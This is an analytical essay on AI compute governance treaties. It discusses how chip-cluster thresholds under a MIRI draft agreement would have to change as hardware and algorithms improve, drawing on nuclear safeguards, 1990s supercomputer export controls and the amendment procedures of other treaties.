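The difference is rarely zero, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. The IAEA therefore compares it with the expected error, which is about 1 per cent at a plant that separates plutonium from used fuel. A plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year could be out by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, without any theft. A difference larger than the expected error leads to new measurements and questions, but does not prove diversion. In 2003 Japan announced that its Tokai plant was 206 kilograms of plutonium short after 25 years of operation, then recalculated the shortfall as 59 kilograms.

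Chips are easier to account for than bulk nuclear material, such as uranium powder, because inspectors can count them. Once every chip is on a register, the inspectors' count should match it exactly, as it should for sealed fuel rods. It is harder to establish how many chips exist when the register begins. When South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, the IAEA spent about two years checking old operating records before it accepted the country's declared stock of enriched uranium, even though South Africa was cooperating.

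Suppose sellers' records show that 5 million chips entered a country. The country declares 4.7 million and proves that it destroyed 100,000, which leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. If owners scrapped between 50,000 and 250,000 chips before anyone kept records of scrapping, the country could be hiding anywhere from zero to 150,000 chips. If they were H100s, 150,000 chips could complete a banned run in under two hours.

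A treaty would have to set a limit on how much computing power each country could leave unexplained. A limit of 1 per cent of each country's total, as at a plutonium plant, would allow the United States 360,000 H100-equivalents and China only 50,000. Setting the same number of H100-equivalents for both would be fairer and would correspond more closely to the danger, but the United States would have to account for its chips about seven times as precisely as China would.

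## Changing the thresholds as chips and algorithms improve

A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would need regular revision. As chips improve, that much computing power gets cheaper and a fixed threshold covers more ordinary owners, which is a reason to raise it. But better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let the same chips train more capable models.

### Faster and cheaper chips

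When NVIDIA released the H100 in 2022, an owner needed 17 of its fastest chips to exceed the threshold. Measured by TPP, two Rubins are now enough. NVIDIA's fastest chip has improved about 1.7-fold a year since then, and at that pace a single data-centre chip would exceed the threshold by about 2028.

Gaming cards have improved more slowly. From the RTX 3090 to the RTX 5090, TPP rose about 28% a year. At that rate, no single gaming card would reach 16 H100-equivalents until about 2040.

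How many people own such hardware depends on its price. Commonly cited estimates put the long-run gain in GPU speed per dollar at roughly 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall from about $500,000 in 2025 to $135,000 in 2030 and $36,000 in 2035. Many small firms could then own a covered cluster, though few households would.

Recently, however, prices have risen. An RTX 5090 cost about $4,700 per H100-equivalent at launch, but the cheapest American listings in September 2026 were about $12,000 per H100-equivalent. Data-centre chips still cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a November 2026 list of its publications.

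The MIRI draft would slow this pressure by restricting research into faster or more efficient AI chips and letting the Executive Council limit how many chips factories make each year. If those rules held, the price of 16 H100-equivalents would fall mainly because existing chip designs became cheaper.

### More capable models from the same chips

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a given AI capability. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of threefold a year, and conclude that the size of cluster that inspectors must monitor also has to fall threefold a year to give the same assurance:

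threshold after t years = 16 ÷ 3^t

That gives a threshold of about 5 H100-equivalents after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. By then nobody could keep even one H100 outside a monitored facility.

The threshold would fall to the level of a single RTX 5090, 0.42 H100-equivalents, after 3.3 years. If gaming cards kept getting faster at their past rate, it would fall to the level of the best card then available after 2.7 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to do so even if it worked.

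The limits on training runs would have to fall as well. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that with better algorithms, a dangerous model could be trained without exceeding the limit, even inside a monitored facility. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the threshold for a ban would have to fall from 10^24 FLOP to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP after three years.

The calculation also has to start from mid-2025, because Scher and colleagues chose their limits with the algorithms of that time in mind. By December 2026, about 16 months later, the formula already gives 3.7 H100-equivalents. They set 10^24 FLOP low enough to leave some room for algorithmic progress, but nobody knows how much. One way to gauge it is to compare 10^24 FLOP with the largest known training run, which used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would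 match that run after 5.7 years.

Each cut would also make the rules apply to new owners. If cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent between 0.6 and 0.8, cutting the threshold to a third roughly doubles the number of covered clusters. Three such cuts would multiply it by 7 to 14, and the added clusters would be the hardest to find. This is another reason to register data-centre chips well below the threshold from the start. Aarne and Petrie note that a register makes it much easier to extend oversight later if smaller clusters turn out to be more dangerous than expected.

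### How certain the threefold rate is

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues' 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 blog post, lists three other estimates between about threefold and fourfold a year, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives 3.5-fold.

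Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how fast the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability fell, using models that reached each level with less computation than any before them. The weighted average is a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median is 16-fold. Its author, Aaron Scher, who also co-wrote the MIRI draft, expects the true rate to be about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200.

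Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, has also raised his estimate. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Epoch AI, February 2026), his best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He warns that the evidence is poor because companies rarely disclose how much computation they use, and a few odd cases can distort a trend. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training computation. At that rate, the gain over a year would be more than 200 million-fold.

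The table shows what different rates would mean for a threshold that starts at 16 H100-equivalents.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years until it meets one RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.7 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 9.0 |
| 2.2-fold | 7.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| 3-fold (MIRI draft) | 5.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.016 | 1.6 |
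| 20-fold | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 1.2 |
| 60-fold | 0.27 | 0.004 | 0.0001 | 0.9 |

At tenfold a year, the threshold after three years would be lower than the speed of the chip in a 2023 iPhone Pro.

**Progress that depends on scale.** The two lowest rates in the table come from a dispute over what the estimates measure. Some improvements save the same share of computation in a training run of any size, while others save a larger share in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the computation needed by a factor of 2 at 10^15 FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

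In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed newer components from a small language model and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well. Together, the components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of ten. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's language models, saved much more, and the savings grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI interprets the paper's results as showing a 6.3-fold gain from this change at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold gain at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

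For small runs, Gundlach and colleagues can account for a gain in algorithmic efficiency of less than 100-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 1.5-fold a year at most. Ho and colleagues had estimated 22,000-fold for the same period. At 10^23 FLOP, the new results imply about 2.2-fold a year, but that is a long extrapolation because none of the experiments went beyond 10^18 FLOP. The new results also leave out improvements made after a model's main training.

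If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the threshold could fall more slowly, because a treaty that capped all runs at 10^24 FLOP would block gains that appear only in larger runs. The slowest rate in the table would still be too optimistic, because a run of 10^24 FLOP is a million times larger than their biggest experiment.

Ho suspects that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, including text written by other models. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and took 3 per cent as much computation to train.

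Distillation helps a small developer catch up with an existing model, but not overtake it. Catching up matters less under the MIRI draft, which lets people keep using existing models. The highest rates in the table measure this kind of catching up, so they probably overstate how fast the threshold has to fall to prevent new capabilities. They would be the right rates if a dangerous model already existed and the aim was to stop others from reproducing it.

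### AI systems that find algorithms

All these rates describe progress made mostly by people. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and test many versions of a program. It had sped up one component of the software for training Google's Gemini models by 23 per cent, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. In November 2026 Khanna, Putterman and Song published a faster method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They credited the main ideas to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

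AI models have so far been less successful at inventing better ways to train AI. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, from October 2026, Epoch AI asked models to match the gain from a recent training method developed by humans. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of that gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, neither having seen the method. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of it.

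AI is at least making the researchers' programming faster. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2 per cent of working days in spring 2025 and about 8 per cent a year later. It also lists a July 2026 report arguing that even fully automated research might hit a limit, because millions of AI researchers would still have to divide up their work and recombine the results.

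This research is a problem for a coverage rule because it can run on chips the rule does not cover. Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could drive rapid progress just by running, without a large training run. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem capable of this, but that judgement is now more than a year old.

### Restricting research to slow the fall

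MIRI proposes slowing algorithmic progress itself. Article VIII of its draft restricts research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of AI chips. The technical body would classify each activity as prohibited or controlled, and governments would have to monitor the controlled ones. Work on medicine, robotics or climate models could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

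Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because few people do this work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, check where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. In monitored facilities, any training run above 10^22 FLOP could use only approved techniques, so an unfamiliar method in the code would suggest forbidden research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent papers mentions more than 20 ways to verify such restrictions, and singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology.

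The restrictions would have to hold algorithmic progress to at most 1.2-fold a year for the threshold to stay above one RTX 5090 for 20 years, or below about 1.45-fold a year for it to stay there for ten. A single breakthrough could also equal years of progress at those rates. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, and a gain of that size would lower a threshold of 16 to 2.2 at once. Other approaches to AI might need far less computation than today's, and a few people with ordinary computers could work on them.

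Limits on hardware would help the research ban somewhat, because a ban on large runs would slow research even before anyone enforced the research ban. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of computation to develop and validate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* assumes a similar link. In its model, halving the growth rate of computation halves the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

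MIRI's answer is most convincing if new methods come from a small, known group of people who need large experiments. It is much weaker if AI models can do the research on 16 H100s, or if already published methods are enough to build something dangerous.

### Following the frontier instead

Aarne and Petrie would govern only the "ever-moving frontier" and rely on the leaders to prepare defences. They accept that reaching any given capability will take less and less computation, but argue that better algorithms help the leaders too.

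The findings of Gundlach and colleagues support part of this, since improvements that depend on scale help large developers more than small ones. The lead can also be long enough to be useful. A hidden cluster that trains with a thousandth of the leader's computation would need about six years to reach the leader's present level if efficiency improved threefold a year, and three years if it improved tenfold.

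The approach works if those years give enough time to build a defence. That is plausible for software, where a defender with a better model can find and repair flaws first. Scher and colleagues doubt it for biological weapons, and they expect at least one danger to emerge that is too hard to defend against. The approach also can't work under a halt, because a halt stops the leaders too.

Whether a threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to cover only frontier models has to rise as leading developers use more computation, or it will cover more and more ordinary models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the European Union's threshold has stayed at 10^25 FLOP while the computation used for leading models doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. A threshold meant to keep a capability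 from appearing anywhere has to fall as better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach that capability.

### How supercomputer export limits rose

The United States had to keep revising the computing threshold in its 1990s export controls on supercomputers. The controls were meant to keep fast machines from foreign nuclear weapons programmes and other military users. The government measured speed by composite theoretical performance, in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops).

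From January 1996 the limits depended on the destination country. The later rows of the table give the limits for a group of countries that included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

| Announced | Limit (Mtops) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| 1993–94 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| October 1995 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Exports needing a licence |
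| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Exports needing a licence |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Exports needing a licence |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Exports needing a licence |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Exports needing a licence |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Exports needing a licence |

The export-control limit on computer speed for civilian buyers rose 27-fold in about six years, mainly because ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999, for example, Apple's Power Mac G4 desktop was fast enough to fall under the controls. Congress had slowed changes in 1997 by requiring the president to justify any increase in the speed at which exporters had to notify the government, and then wait 180 days. In 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

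Separate limits for civilian and military buyers worked badly because an exporter had to know who the buyer really was. In 1996 a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained four computers from the American company Silicon Graphics without a licence. The US government dropped the distinction in August 2000.

Clusters were a greater problem because a buyer could link many computers that were each below the limit. In December 2000, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, called the control system ineffective partly for this reason.

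In 2006 the government also replaced the unit with adjusted peak performance, which counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. It multiplies a processor's speed by 0.9 if the processor is specially designed to work on long lists of numbers, and by 0.3 otherwise. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations a second. Even with the lower weight, one H100 performs about 20 trillion, or about 27 times that limit.

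### A test for whether a threshold can work

The 1996 limits drew on *Building on the Basics*, a 1995 study by Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart for the US government. The study argued that a threshold makes sense only if it lies above the speed of computers that officials cannot control and below the speed that dangerous uses need. If no threshold can meet both conditions, the control either fails or prevents nothing important. Whether officials can control a computer depends on its size and price, how many people already own one, how easily owners can upgrade it and how much it depends on the maker's support.

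A 1995 study judged that exports of computers of up to 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops (millions of theoretical operations per second) could not be controlled, and expected that level to reach about 7,000 by 1997. Many of the military uses it examined needed about 7,000 Mtops, and others needed 10,000 or more, so computers powerful enough for many of these uses would soon be uncontrollable. In 1998 the General Accounting Office objected that the study gave too little evidence that these computers were uncontrollable. But the government kept raising the export limit, eventually well past 10,000 Mtops, and so stopped trying to control many of the uses that had justified the limit.

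The test's result for AI chips depends on who enforces the threshold and what counts as dangerous. For domestic police, the uncontrollable level is at least one gaming card. For governments checking on each other, it is about 100 H100-equivalents, since the MIRI researchers hope for reliable verification only above that size. In the table, the dangerous level is the cluster size needed to finish a given training run in two years, using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed.

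| Enforcement and dangerous run | Uncontrollable up to | Dangerous from | Gap closes at 3-fold a year | Gap closes at 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic, 10^24 FLOP | 0.42 | 16 | 3.3 years | 1.6 years |
| Between states, 10^24 FLOP | 100 | 16 | No gap | No gap |
| Between states, 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100 | 8,000 | 4 years | 1.9 years |

The first row is generous, because police would also struggle to find a cluster of 16 chips. The second row has no gap even at the start, so the threshold there can serve only as domestic law. The third row is based on the assumption that danger begins at the scale of the largest known training run, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold, but only for a few years.

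Supercomputer controls came under pressure mostly because the computers that could not be controlled kept getting faster. With AI, the amount of computing power needed to be dangerous is also falling as algorithms improve. Raising the limit was tolerable in 2000, but under a halt it would permit what the agreement is meant to prevent. Research restrictions are an attempt to stop the dangerous level from falling, so that it stays above what uncontrolled computers can do.

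Training across scattered clusters could shorten the time before the thresholds need to be lowered. MIRI's summary describes a simulation by Robi Rahman in which less than $4 billion of hardware, split into clusters too small to be covered, was enough for a training run of more than 10^26 FLOP. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the hardware to reach the same capability would cost about $150 million after three years, even if chip prices don't fall.

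### Who changes the number

The MIRI draft assigns most of this work to its technical body, which can require tests of models trained in declared facilities and use the results to propose new thresholds. Ordinary changes stand unless the United States or China vetoes them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the body's director-general can immediately change the training limits, the cluster threshold or the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it by consensus. The Council would also hold a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval might need to be shorter. If the right threshold fell threefold a year, it would fall 27-fold between conferences.

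An emergency cut to the threshold would achieve little in 30 days. If the director-general lowered it from 16 to 8 H100-equivalents, owners of two standard servers would have a covered cluster. But the draft allows 120 days even for the first round of chip moves, so the cut could lapse before anyone had moved a server. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could renew it.

The tests could also miss major progress by a secret group, because declared runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques. The technical body would need its own researchers to try out methods found through inspections and whistleblowers.

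Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as protection against political pressure to relax the rules. But it also makes the threshold hard to lower, and an unchanged threshold becomes less restrictive each year as algorithms improve. China or the United States could loosen the agreement by blocking each cut.

Scher and colleagues suggest that a treaty on AI could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's easier procedure for technical changes. A normal amendment to the convention needs the support of a majority of all members, with none voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. For technical changes to the annexes, the convention's Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If it favours the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change takes effect 180 days later. If a member objects, the full conference of members decides.

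The Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for changing its schedules works, but slowly. States proposed adding the Novichok family of nerve agents in late 2018, after the Salisbury poisoning, and the change took effect in June 2020, about 20 months later. At MIRI's rate, a cluster threshold should fall about sixfold in that time. Even an unopposed change can take almost a year, in which the threshold should fall threefold.

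The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. Its members first try to agree by consensus on faster cuts to chemicals it already controls. As a last resort, a two-thirds majority can impose the cuts on every member without new ratification. The United States and China would be unlikely to accept being outvoted on AI.

**A fixed formula** would avoid the veto. The treaty could lower the threshold threefold every year unless the Council agreed to stop, so a deadlock would tighten the rules. Owners could also plan ahead. But nobody knows the right rate. After three years, the threshold would be 2 H100-equivalents if it fell twofold a year, and almost zero if it fell 50-fold a year. It would also keep falling until it covered household computers, whether or not algorithms had improved.

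Aarne and Petrie expect governments to renegotiate thresholds continuously, because nothing could force a country that makes its own chips to accept a new threshold. They would also allow larger unmonitored clusters if oversight worked well or defences improved. That suits an agreement about the frontier, where a delay leaves the leaders ahead. For a halt, it might be better to lower the thresholds automatically by a modest amount each year. The technical body could make deeper cuts quickly, and cancelling any cut would require both powers to agree. The first yearly cuts would mostly affect small laboratories and firms, so the treaty would have to give them time and help to move their chips.

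A limit on capability itself would adjust automatically as algorithms improved. In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on successive limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested measuring this by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. In December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit capability, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. And an inspector who finds 20 chips in a basement has no model to test, so a treaty with a capability limit would still need a cluster threshold.
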